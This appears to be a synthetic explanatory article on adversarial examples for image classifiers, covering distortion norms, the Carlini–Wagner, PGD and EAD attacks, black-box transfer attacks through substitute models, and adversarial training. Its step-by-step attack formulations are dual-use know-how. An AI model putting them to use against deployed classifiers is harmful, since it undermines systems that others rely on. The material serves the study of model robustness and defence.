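# Sparse L1 adversarial examples, how well they transfer between models, and their use in adversarial training

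## Adversarial examples, distortion norms and transfer attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In photographs the change is often too faint for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found such a change for every image they tried, and an image altered to fool one neural network often fooled another that they had trained separately.

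There are several ways to measure how much an adversarial example changes an image. The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all the pixel values. Attacks that keep this sum small tend to alter only a few pixels. In 2017 and 2018, researchers reported that these sparse examples fool other models more often than examples made under the more common measures, and that adding them to a model's training data makes the model harder to attack.

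### Image classifiers and their attackers

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel intensities and returns a label. The intensities are usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, with one per pixel in a greyscale image and three in a colour image. A neural network turns them, layer by layer, into one raw score per label, called a logit. The logits for an image x are written Z(x). The softmax then converts them into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the classifier returns "cat".

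Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It does this using a gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The same computation can give the gradient with respect to the pixels. Most attacks start from this pixel gradient, keeping the weights fixed and changing the image to raise the loss.

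An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) considered only targeted attacks. They either chose the target at random from the wrong labels (the "average case") or tried all of them and kept the easiest or the hardest. The distinction between untargeted and targeted attacks matters most when there are many labels. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) remarked that an untargeted attack on a classifier with a thousand classes may only make it mistake one breed of sled dog for another. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the model classifies as the attacker wants, so the same set of images can have a high untargeted success rate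 and a low targeted one.

### Four ways to measure a change

Without a limit on the change the problem is trivial. An attacker who may move every pixel by half the intensity range can turn any picture into uniform grey. So attacks work with the perturbation δ, the difference between the changed image and the original, and keep its size (the distortion) small. Most measures of size belong to one family:

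‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The L1 norm (p = 1) is the sum of the absolute changes, and the L2 norm (p = 2) is the Euclidean length of the perturbation. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and in the limit the L-infinity norm is the size of the largest single change. L0 is the number of nonzero entries. It is not strictly a norm, because doubling a perturbation leaves it the same. L0 is ambiguous for colour images, because some authors, including Carlini and Wagner, count changed pixels, while others count changed colour values, of which each pixel has three.

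In an image with four pixel values, two perturbations can have the same L1 size even if one puts the whole change on a single pixel and the other spreads it evenly across all four.

| Perturbation δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel by 0.8, then spreads that change evenly over four pixels, so that each changes by 0.2. The L2 size of the change falls from 0.8 to √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4 and its L-infinity size falls from 0.8 to 0.2, but its L1 size remains 0.8. An attacker therefore has a reason to change many pixels slightly when limiting L2 or L-infinity distortion, but not when limiting L1 distortion.

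A budget, written ε, is the largest distortion an attack may use, and it is meaningful only for a specified norm. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images with 3,072 values each, *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) gives the customary budgets as 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. An L1 budget of 12 allows an attack to change twelve values from their minimum to their maximum, or all 3,072 by about one step of the 256-step intensity scale. The L-infinity budget allows eight such steps on every value at once, which comes to an L1 distortion of about 96. The three budgets are conventions for different problems and do not represent the same amount of change.

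### Computing an adversarial example

Two common versions of the attacker's problem are to find the smallest change that achieves a given result and to find the most damaging change within a given size limit.

The Carlini–Wagner attack takes the first route. For an image x and a wanted label t, its L2 version solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1,

where

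f(x′) = max( [largest logit other than t] − [logit of t], −κ ).

The bracketed difference is positive while another label leads and negative once t leads. The floor at −κ removes any benefit from increasing t's lead beyond κ. Once t leads by κ, the second term can't decrease further, so only the size of δ remains to be reduced. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still produces the target label.

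The confidence margin κ (kappa) sets how far the target label t must lead the runner-up before the attack stops. With κ = 0, the attack stops as soon as t is barely ahead, and any slight further change to the image may undo the misclassification, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). With κ = 10, t must be about 22,000 times as probable as the runner-up. This requires more distortion, but the image is then more likely to fool another model with slightly different decision boundaries. Carlini and Wagner proposed using high-margin examples to test this kind of transfer.

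The second route begins with a one-step method. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, computed the gradient of the loss once and moved every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down according to the gradient's sign. Kurakin and his co-authors repeated the step many times at a smaller size, one intensity level per step, and after each step clipped every pixel back to within ε of its original value. The literature calls this the iterative fast gradient method, or I-FGM. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the general form:

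xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(gradient of the loss at xₖ) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves the point to the nearest allowed image whenever a step leaves the budget. Under an L-infinity budget, the projection is the same clipping that I-FGM uses. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started the procedure from a random point inside the budget and made it the standard attack of its kind. Other norms need a different step and projection. PGD in this form has no counterpart to κ and increases the loss as far as it can within the budget.

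### Attacking through a substitute

Both methods need gradients, so they require access to the model itself. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. Gray-box attackers fall between the two and may, for instance, know the architecture but not the weights.

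In a transfer attack, an attacker without access to the target model's internals obtains a source model for the same task, computes adversarial examples on it with any white-box method, and submits those images unchanged to the target model. The attack works only to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, and the first experiments suggested that they often do. Szegedy and his co-authors found that examples transferred between networks with different numbers of layers, and even between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

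*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, describes two ways to get the source model. The attacker can train one on their own data, but transfer is never complete and they can't improve the odds. Or they can query the target, record its answers and train the source model to imitate them. More effort then brings the source model closer to the target. This second approach requires very little access, since the attacker in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) sees only the label that the target assigns to each input.

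Published transfer experiments usually give the attacker more knowledge of the target than the term "black-box" implies. Mądry and colleagues, for example, describe a transfer attacker who may know the target's rough architecture and training data, which NIST's definitions would class as a gray-box attacker. Any transfer result therefore depends on how closely the source model resembles the target, as well as on the norm the attack used.

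### Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training puts attacked images, with their correct labels, into the training process. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

minimise over θ the average, over images x with labels y, of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, L for the loss and S for the set of allowed perturbations, such as all those within a given L-infinity budget. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network in the usual way on the images that the attack returns. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the results. Danskin's theorem supports this procedure for smooth functions. Neural networks do not quite meet its conditions, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments to show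 that the loss goes down.

Adversarial training needs a strong inner attack. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that training against a one-step attack can produce a network on which that attack finds only weak perturbations, even though stronger ones exist nearby. The choice of S matters just as much, because a low value of the formula indicates robustness only to the perturbations in S, and most researchers have defined S using one norm at a time.

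An older variant that uses less compute generates a batch of adversarial examples once, adds them to the training set with the correct labels, and retrains the network. The examples are computed against the network before retraining and are not updated as it changes. Both procedures are called "adversarial training", and results from one may not hold for the other.

### The datasets

Papers on this topic often use three image datasets. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits in ten classes, with 784 pixels per image and 60,000 training images. CIFAR-10 contains small colour images, also in ten classes. The version of ImageNet used here contains much larger photographs in a thousand classes. Inception v3, a network often used with ImageNet, takes images of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 values.

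MNIST is an unusual dataset for testing small perturbations because its pixels are nearly all black or white. Rounding each pixel to the nearer of the two removes many small changes. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this rounding gives robustness similar to that of adversarial training, and nothing comparable exists for natural photographs. Findings on MNIST therefore need checking on other datasets.

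### The neglected norm and the two claims

By 2017 nearly all work on adversarial examples measured distortion in L2 or L-infinity, partly by convention. Szegedy et al. had minimised L2 distortion in the first paper, and Carlini and Wagner chose L0, L2 and L-infinity because earlier work had used them. They added that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave another argument for L-infinity. Digital images commonly store 8 bits per value, so they reasoned that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, however many pixels are changed. Yet these changes can add up to a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, shifting every input by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε·m·n, which grows with n while the L-infinity distortion stays at ε.

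Convenience probably played a part too. The squared L2 norm is smooth, and the L-infinity step is a one-line formula. The L1 norm, however, has a corner at zero, and the steepest step under only an L1 limit changes a single input value. As late as 2021, Croce and Hein wrote that PGD had no established standard form for L1.

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, thought the omission of L1 strange, since it was already a standard tool in image restoration and in recovering sparse signals. It is also the usual substitute for L0, which gradient methods cannot minimise directly. They built the EAD attack by adding an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective. They write in the abstract that it "leads to improved attack transferability and complements adversarial training". They claim that L1 examples do better than L2 and L-infinity examples in transfer attacks, and that training a network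 on L1 and L2 examples together can make it more resilient still, because L1 examples add something that L2 examples lack.

Whether one norm's examples transfer better than another's depends on what the comparison holds equal. It can hold distortion equal, but when the perturbations have different shapes, their distortions can match in only one norm at a time. It can instead hold equal the margin κ on the source model, which doesn't measure distortion. Calling a network "more resilient" can also mean two things: that fewer attacks succeed within a fixed budget, or that every attack still succeeds but needs a somewhat larger change.

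## How an L1 limit shapes a perturbation

A model with four inputs is enough to show why an L1 limit favours a few large changes and an L-infinity limit favours many small ones.

### A model with four inputs

In a simple example, a linear model computes a score by multiplying its four inputs by the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 and adding the results. An attacker has to lower the score by 0.8 to change the label and wants to do it with the smallest possible change to the inputs. Any input the attacker changes has to decrease, so only the sizes of the changes matter here.

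Moving any input by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the perturbation's L1 norm. That move lowers the score by 0.04 on the first input, by 0.02 on the second and by only 0.01 on each of the other two. The attacker should therefore change only the first input, which has to move by 0.8/4 = 0.2.

Under L2, the size of a perturbation depends on the squares of the changes, so each equal step in the same input adds more to the sum of squares than the last. At some point, changing the second input adds less for the same effect on the output, and later the same is true of the others. The smallest perturbation changes each input in proportion to its weight. The multiplier is 0.8 divided by 22, the sum of the squared weights, so the changes are about 0.145, 0.073, 0.036 and 0.036.

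The L-infinity norm measures only the largest change, so after moving the first input, the attacker can move the other three by the same amount without increasing the norm. The weights add up to 8, so all four inputs move by 0.8/8 = 0.1.

| Smallest change in | Size of each change | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.2, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L2 | (0.145, 0.073, 0.036, 0.036) | 4 | 0.291 | 0.171 | 0.145 |
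| L-infinity | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

All three perturbations have the same effect on the model. The L1 solution changes one input and the L-infinity solution changes all four, but they have the same L2 norm. The L-infinity solution has twice the L1 norm of the L1 solution and half its L-infinity norm.

### The general rule

The effect of a perturbation δ on a linear score with weights w is the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ, written w·δ. Each norm puts a ceiling on this effect:

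|w·δ| ≤ (largest |wᵢ|) × ‖δ‖₁

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖₂ × ‖δ‖₂

|w·δ| ≤ (sum of all |wᵢ|) × ‖δ‖∞

In the example, the three multipliers are 4, 4.69 and 8. Dividing 0.8 by each gives 0.2, 0.171 and 0.1, the smallest sizes in the table. An attacker can always reach the ceiling by choosing the right δ. The norm that applies to the weights is the dual of the norm that applies to the perturbation. The dual of Lp is Lq, where 1/p + 1/q = 1, so L1 and L-infinity are each other's duals and L2 is its own.

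Over a small enough region, a neural network behaves almost linearly, with the gradient of the loss taking the place of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* to show that an attack limited to a perturbation whose Lp norm is at most ε can raise the loss by about ε times the Lq norm of the gradient. For an L1 attack, that norm is the largest absolute entry of the gradient, and for an L-infinity attack it is the sum of all the absolute entries. The rule is exact only for infinitesimal changes, but in their experiments this first-order effect outweighed the higher-order ones.

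The rule also gives a way to compare budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that if every gradient entry had the same size, attacks in different norms would do equal damage when their budgets grew with the number of inputs d as d^(1/p). For CIFAR-10, an L-infinity budget of 8/255 would then correspond to an L1 budget of about 96, but the customary L1 budget is 12, an eighth of that. An L1 attack at the customary budget can therefore do as much first-order damage as the L-infinity attack only if the gradient is so uneven that the entries for the inputs it changes are about eight times the average size.

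By the same reasoning, an L1 attack need not be sparse when several inputs have equal influence. If the four weights were all 2, the attacker would need a total change of 0.4 and could divide it among the inputs in any way. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) states the general result that when several gradient entries tie for largest, any split of the budget among them is optimal. Exact ties are unlikely in a trained network, but when entries are nearly tied, spreading the change among them adds little to the total needed.

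### When a pixel runs out of room

By this rule, the best L1 step puts the whole budget on one value. An image can't take such a step when the budget is 12, because pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Croce and Hein worked out the best step under these limits.

Each value can move as far as 0 or 1, depending on which way the gradient points. The attacker ranks the values by the size of their gradient entries and moves the one with the largest entry as far as it will go, then the second, and so on until the budget runs out. The last value moves only as far as the remaining budget allows.

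In the four-input model, suppose that the first input starts at 0.1 and the others at 0.5. The first input can fall by only 0.1 before it reaches 0, which lowers the score by 0.4. The attacker must get the remaining 0.4 by moving the second input by 0.2. The total L1 change rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and two inputs change instead of one. The L-infinity solution, which moves every input by 0.1, still works. Pixel limits therefore matter much more for L1 attacks than for the others.

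How many values does such a step change? Croce and Hein calculated this for an image whose pixel values are random and uniform between 0 and 1. The room at each value is then also uniform, with an average of one half, so a budget of ε should fill roughly 2ε values. They also proved a lower bound on the expected number:

expected number of changed values ≥ (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2

The brackets mean rounding down, and the bound holds if ε is at most about half the number of inputs. The proof adds up, for each m, the probability that the first m − 1 values don't use up the budget. With ε = 12, this is certain for m up to 13, since twelve values can change by at most 12 in total. For m from 14 to 25, the probability is at least one half, because the total room in m − 1 values is as likely to fall below (m − 1)/2 as above it. These terms add up to at least 13 + 6 = 19, slightly more than the 18.5 given by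 the formula. The exact expected number of changed values is about 24.67, less than 1% of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

Real images are not random noise. In an image made up entirely of black and white pixels, each value can move either a full unit or not at all in the direction the attack pushes it, so a budget of 12 would flip exactly 12 values. The calculation also covers only one step, while most attacks take many and recompute the gradient each time. Still, Croce and Hein found that the later steps of their attack changed about 2ε values on average. The number varied between models, and nothing in the attack forces it to be near 2ε.

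If an attacker ignores the pixel limits and clips the image only at the end, a sparse perturbation can lose most of its effect, because it consists of a few very large changes. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) explains that clipping makes little difference to an ordinary dense perturbation, since few pixels leave the valid range. In the sparse case it describes, the fooling rate after clipping was only 13%.

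### Small in L1 does not mean sparse

The idea that L1 limits produce sparse changes goes back at least to *Understanding Adversarial Training* (2015), which notes that the steepest step in an L1 ball changes "only one or a small number of the entries". The sparsity comes from the attacker choosing that step, since an L1 limit also allows a small change to every value.

A perturbation that changes at most 12 values has an L1 size of at most 12, because no value can change by more than 1. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concludes from this that resisting an L1 attacker is strictly harder than resisting an L0 attacker with the same budget.

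Minimising L1 and minimising L0 are also different problems. In the four-input model, moving the first input by 0.2, the second by 0.4 or the third by 0.8 changes only one input, so all three perturbations have the same L0 norm, but the first has the smallest L1 norm. *SparseFool* (2018) follows the usual practice of minimising L1 in place of L0, which often gives a sparse perturbation, but not necessarily the sparsest one.

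Counting changed values has another drawback, which is that tiny changes count as much as large ones. Suppose that an attack changes 20 values by 0.5 and another 3,000 by 0.0001. Its L0 distortion is 3,020, although nearly all of the change is in 20 places. A better measure for this purpose is the effective support:

effective support = ‖δ‖₁² / ‖δ‖₂²

The ratio is about 21 for this perturbation. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (Lopes, 2012) proposed it as a stable alternative to L0 in signal processing. It is at least 1 and at most the number of nonzero values, which it equals only when those values are all the same size. Doubling the perturbation doesn't change the ratio.

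In the four-input problem, the effective support is 1 for the L1 solution, about 2.9 for L2 and 4 for L-infinity. The L2 solution changes all four inputs, but half of the total change is in the first. There are other reasonable ways to count. *The Effective Number of Nonzeros* (2026) places effective support in a family of measures that runs from L0 to the L1 size divided by the largest change. For the L2 solution, those two measures are 4 and 2.

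### Attacks with a cap on each value

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested how much an attack loses when it has to use the spread-out changes that an L1 budget permits. They kept the L1 budget fixed and capped how far any single value could move, lowering the cap in stages from 1, which is no restriction, to 2/255.

A cap on how far any single value can move works like the pixel limits, except that it applies to every value. In the original four-input problem, a cap of 0.15 lets the first input lower the score by 0.6, and the second input has to supply the rest by moving 0.1. This raises the L1 norm from 0.2 to 0.25. At a cap of 0.1, the only solution left is the L-infinity one, which has an L1 norm of 0.4. In general, an attack with L1 budget B and cap c can move the B/c values with the largest gradient entries by the full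 c, if the pixels have enough room. To first order, this changes the score by B times the average of those entries, compared with B times the largest entry when there is no limit on single values. So a cap should weaken the attack only slightly when many of the model's gradient entries are nearly as large as the largest.

Shirian and colleagues tested two ordinary networks on each of three datasets, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. CIFAR-100 has small images like those of CIFAR-10, but in a hundred classes. The researchers ran three untargeted attacks on each network: APGD and SLIDE, which are forms of PGD adapted to L1, and FMN, which searches for the smallest successful change. The L1 budget was 4 for both CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. In each of the 18 resulting settings, the researchers looked for the tightest cap at which the attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate.

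In all 18 settings this cap was 32/255 or lower, and the median was 8/255. With a budget of 4, an attack under a cap of 8/255 has to change at least 128 values to use its whole budget. At the selected caps, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their uncapped success. Also at the median, the largest single change fell by about 80% and effective support nearly tripled. One of the clearest cases was APGD against a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89% to 85%.

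The 97% figure partly follows from the method, since the tightest cap that passes a 95% threshold will often pass it narrowly. The tightness of the caps is more informative. When Shirian and colleagues raised the threshold to 99%, the median cap rose to 32/255, still only an eighth of the full range.

A capped attack might look more spread out simply because it uses less of its budget. To check this, they took each successful capped perturbation, measured its L1 size, and reran the uncapped attack on the same image with exactly that size as the budget. They did this for APGD and SLIDE on one CIFAR-10 network and one ImageNet network. The medians were:

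| Dataset and attack | Largest change, uncapped | Largest change, capped | Effective support, uncapped | Effective support, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, APGD | 0.306 | 0.063 | 37 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10, SLIDE | 0.285 | 0.126 | 38 | 55 |
| ImageNet, APGD | 0.457 | 0.016 | 215 | 1,770 |
| ImageNet, SLIDE | 0.154 | 0.031 | 502 | 981 |

The uncapped attacks succeeded on at least 97% of these images, so most of the images had two successful perturbations with the same L1 size but quite different shapes. Even the uncapped perturbations were less concentrated than the single-step calculation suggests. For a budget of 4, that calculation gives about nine changed values, whereas APGD's effective support on CIFAR-10 was 37.

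The capped perturbations were still far from uniform. With APGD on ImageNet, 1% of the values accounted for about 85% of the total change, compared with 97% without the cap. These attacks don't need very large changes to single values, but they still leave most of the image almost unchanged.

The cap must apply during the search for the attack to work well. When Shirian and colleagues ran APGD without a cap on CIFAR-10 and cut the large changes down to 16/255 afterwards, its success rate was 47%, against 92% when the cap applied throughout. For FMN, the rates were 4% and 92%. An uncapped perturbation depends on its large changes, and the attack can make up for losing them only if it can still use the budget elsewhere.

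The uncapped success rate used as a baseline can be too low. Any perturbation that satisfies a cap is also allowed without one, so a perfect attack could never do better with a cap. Yet against a vision transformer on ImageNet, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255, so the uncapped attack must have missed perturbations that were available to it. The selected cap in this setting, 4/255, reached 106% of the uncapped success rate but only 85% of the best rate APGD reached at any cap. The CIFAR-10 result looks more solid. Giving APGD five attempts per image and FMN five times as many steps raised success with and without the cap, and the capped attacks still reached about 96% of the uncapped success rate.

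### Mixed results on adversarially trained models

Shirian and colleagues also ran APGD and SLIDE against four models trained to resist attacks. For these models, the median selected cap was 64/255, eight times as high as for ordinary models, and the results varied widely.

| Model | Tightest cap, APGD | Tightest cap, SLIDE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1, L2 and L-infinity | 64/255 | 64/255 |
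| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | no cap | 64/255 |
| ImageNet, trained against L-infinity | no cap | 4/255 |

"No cap" means that even 64/255, the loosest cap they tried, cost the attack more than 5% of its success.

The dual-norm argument may explain the APGD column. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, training on L-infinity examples is the same as penalising the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Such a penalty tends to leave a few large entries and many close to zero, for much the same reason that an L1 limit leads to sparse perturbations. An L1 attack on such a model would have only a few coordinates where changes are effective, so a cap would weaken it more. Training on L1 examples penalises only the largest entry, which should make the top entries closer in size.

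The SLIDE results don't fit this explanation well, especially the 4/255 result on ImageNet. But SLIDE is also the less reliable comparison, because its capped and uncapped versions used different methods to bring a perturbation back within the budget. Some of these results also involve small numbers of images. At a budget of 4, APGD fooled the L1-trained model on fewer than 9% of the images, so losing 5% of its successes amounts to about 38 of the 8,706 images.

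Where an attack makes its changes can still matter a lot when the cap is tight. In *Don't Waste the Noise*, Shirian and Vadaei (2026) attacked ten adversarially trained models under caps that averaged 12/255, with a budget that allowed an average change of 4/255 per value. On CIFAR-10 this budget allows an L1 distortion of about 48, four times the customary amount, and an attack has to change roughly a third of the values to use it all. Standard attacks adapted to these limits spread the change almost evenly, with about 11% of it in the tenth of locations where the model was most sensitive. Shirian and Vadaei added a term to the attack's objective that rewards changes in sensitive locations and penalises them elsewhere. This raised the share in the most sensitive tenth to between 19% and 30%, and the success rate by 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points, depending on the model. In a separate comparison,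 an adapted version of L1-APGD was stronger than the attack with the added term.

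## How L1 adversarial examples are computed

EAD looks for the smallest change that produces the target label, while SLIDE and L1-APGD increase the model's loss as much as they can within a fixed limit on the change's size. Unlike ordinary gradient attacks, all three subtract the same amount from the size of every pixel's change and set any change smaller than that amount to zero.

### The EAD objective

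Chen and colleagues made EAD by adding one term to the Carlini–Wagner attack. For an image x and a wanted label t, EAD solves

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The attack loss f, its confidence margin κ, and the constant c work as they do in the Carlini–Wagner attack. The L1 weight β is new, and setting it to 0 gives the Carlini–Wagner attack. Statisticians call the sum of an L1 and a squared L2 penalty an elastic net, and use it to pick a few relevant variables out of many.

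Changing one pixel by t adds βt to the L1 term and t² to the squared L2 term. When t is tiny, t² is almost zero, so the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has only the squared term, can make thousands of faint changes with very little penalty. The L1 term grows at the same rate however small the change is.

Even when β is small, the L1 term matters a great deal in practice because of how EAD applies it. Growth rates alone would suggest that it hardly matters. The squared term grows at a rate of 2t and the L1 term at a rate of β, so the L1 term is the stricter of the two only while t is below β/2. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 in most of their experiments, which puts the crossover at 0.0005, well below one step of the 256-step intensity scale.

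### One step of the search

The attack loss and the squared L2 term have a usable gradient, but the L1 term has a corner at zero, exactly where most pixels should end up. EAD therefore handles the two parts separately. It first takes an ordinary gradient step on the smooth part, g = c · f + ‖δ‖₂², with step size α:

z = y − α · (gradient of g at y)

Here y is the current image, adjusted for momentum as described below. EAD then compares each value of z with the corresponding value in the original image. If the two differ by β or less, EAD resets the pixel to its original value. If they differ by more, EAD moves the value of z towards the original by β and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

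Take three pixels that all start at 0.50, with β = 0.01:

| After the gradient step | Change from 0.50 | After the shrink-or-reset step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.506 | +0.006 | 0.50 |
| 0.53 | +0.03 | 0.52 |
| 0.46 | −0.04 | 0.47 |

The first pixel returns to exactly 0.50, and the other two keep most of their change. The L1 size of the perturbation drops from 0.076 to 0.05.

The reset also prevents small changes from adding up. Suppose the gradient moves the first pixel by 0.006 at every step. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, ten such steps could move it by up to 0.06. In EAD, each step starts again from 0.50, so the pixel's value stays there. EAD perturbs a pixel only if a single step can move it by more than β.

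This procedure is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA, a standard method for problems with an L1 penalty. EAD uses a faster version with momentum. After computing the new image xₖ₊₁, it carries on a little further in the direction of the last move:

yₖ₊₁ = xₖ₊₁ + (k/(k + 3)) · (xₖ₊₁ − xₖ)

The next gradient step starts from this point. The fraction is 0 at the first iteration, 1/4 at the second and about 0.97 after a hundred, so the momentum grows as the search settles on a direction. Momentum doesn't stop the reset for a pixel that has stayed at its original value, because that pixel has no previous change to continue.

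### Why β is stronger than it looks

The textbook version of ISTA, applied to a problem with L1 weight λ, subtracts α·λ at each step. The product makes sense, because a shorter gradient step should come with a smaller subtraction. EAD subtracts β whatever the step size. Its steps are therefore those of a problem in which α·λ = β, which gives

effective L1 weight = β/α

The same result follows from considering a pixel that has stopped changing between iterations at a value above its original one. The shrink step lowers it by β each time, so the gradient step must raise it by β, and the gradient of g must have size β/α. At the minimum of an objective with L1 weight λ, the gradient of g at a changed pixel has size λ, so the two conditions agree when λ = β/α. They also agree for unchanged pixels, which keep their original values as long as their gradient is no larger than β/α. The optimality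 proof in the supplement to the EAD paper omits the step size from the shrink step, so as written it holds only for α = 1.

Chen and colleagues started with a step size α of 0.01. Their β of 0.001 therefore acts as an L1 weight of 0.1, a hundred times the nominal value, and the L1 term shrinks changes of up to 0.05, or about 13 intensity steps, more strongly than the L2 term does. They also let α fall during the run while β stayed fixed, so the effective weight doubles to 0.2 by the time α has halved. EAD therefore penalizes small changes more heavily as it runs, and using the same β with a different step size gives a different attack.

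### The search over c and the final choice

If the constant c is too small, the attack never changes the image. On the original image, δ is zero and the squared L2 term has no gradient, so only the attack loss can move a pixel. With the settings above, a pixel leaves its original value only if c times the size of the gradient of f with respect to that pixel exceeds 0.1. The search starts at c = 0.001, where the gradient would have to exceed 100. To first order, this means that moving the pixel across its full range would have to change the gap between two logits by more than 100.

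EAD therefore runs the procedure nine times, raising c after a failure and lowering it after a success. Each run has 1,000 iterations, for a total of 9,000 gradient computations per image. Every image produced in these runs that the model assigns to the target label is a candidate for the final adversarial example. The elastic-net rule picks the candidate with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², while the L1 rule picks the one with the smallest L1 distortion.

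On MNIST with β = 0.001, using the L1 rule instead of the elastic-net rule lowers the average L1 distortion from 17.4 to 14.1 but raises the average L2 distortion from 2.00 to 2.21.

Raising β lowers the L1 distortion only up to a point. On CIFAR-10 under the L1 rule, the average distortion falls from 11.0 at β = 0.00001 to 5.2 at β = 0.005, then rises to 6.6 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking. At β = 0.05 the effective weight is at least 5, so the attack changes a pixel only if its gradient is very strong.

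### Why the tanh substitution does not work well here

To keep each pixel within range, Carlini and Wagner wrote it as (1 + tanh w)/2 and searched over w instead of the pixel value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel stays between 0 and 1, and any standard optimiser can do the search.

An L1 penalty works poorly in this scheme. A standard optimiser uses only the penalty's slope, which is +β just above the pixel's original value and −β just below it, however close the pixel gets. The optimiser therefore keeps stepping over the original value and rarely lands on it, so many pixels keep a small change. The shrink-or-reset step would fix this, but it works on pixel values, not on w. Subtracting a fixed amount from w changes the pixel by an amount that depends on its current value and is almost zero near black or white.

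Chen and colleagues tested the substitution on the elastic-net problem with five values of β from 0 to 0.01. With the substitution, the average L1 distortion on MNIST fell only from 22.5 to 22.3 as β increased, while EAD's fell from 22.6 to 13.6. Changing β had just as little effect with three other optimisers.

Much of this gap, however, comes from the hidden scale of β. The tanh version minimises the objective as written, so its largest L1 weight was 0.01, while EAD at β = 0.01 has an effective weight of at least 1. A fairer match for the tanh version at 0.01 is EAD at β = 0.0001, whose effective weight starts at 0.01. EAD's average L1 distortion is then 6% lower on MNIST (21.0 against 22.3) and 10% lower on CIFAR-10 (10.4 against 11.5). Chen and colleagues did not run the tanh version at the much larger weights where EAD makes most of its savings, so its performance there is unknown.

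### How much distortion EAD saves

Chen and colleagues ran the main comparison between EAD and the Carlini–Wagner attack in 2017, using small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet. They attacked 1,000 images from each of the two smaller datasets and 100 from ImageNet, with κ = 0 and randomly chosen wrong labels as targets. Both attacks succeeded every time. The table gives the averages, with EAD using the L1 rule. The last column is a rough effective support, calculated here as the squared average L1 size divided by the squared average L2 size.

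| Dataset and attack | L1 | L2 | Largest change | Effective support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | 22.5 | 1.97 | 0.51 | 130 |
| MNIST, EAD | 14.1 | 2.21 | 0.77 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini–Wagner | 13.6 | 0.39 | 0.044 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10, EAD | 6.1 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 98 |
| ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner | 232 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 108,000 |
| ImageNet, EAD | 40.9 | 1.60 | 0.29 | 655 |

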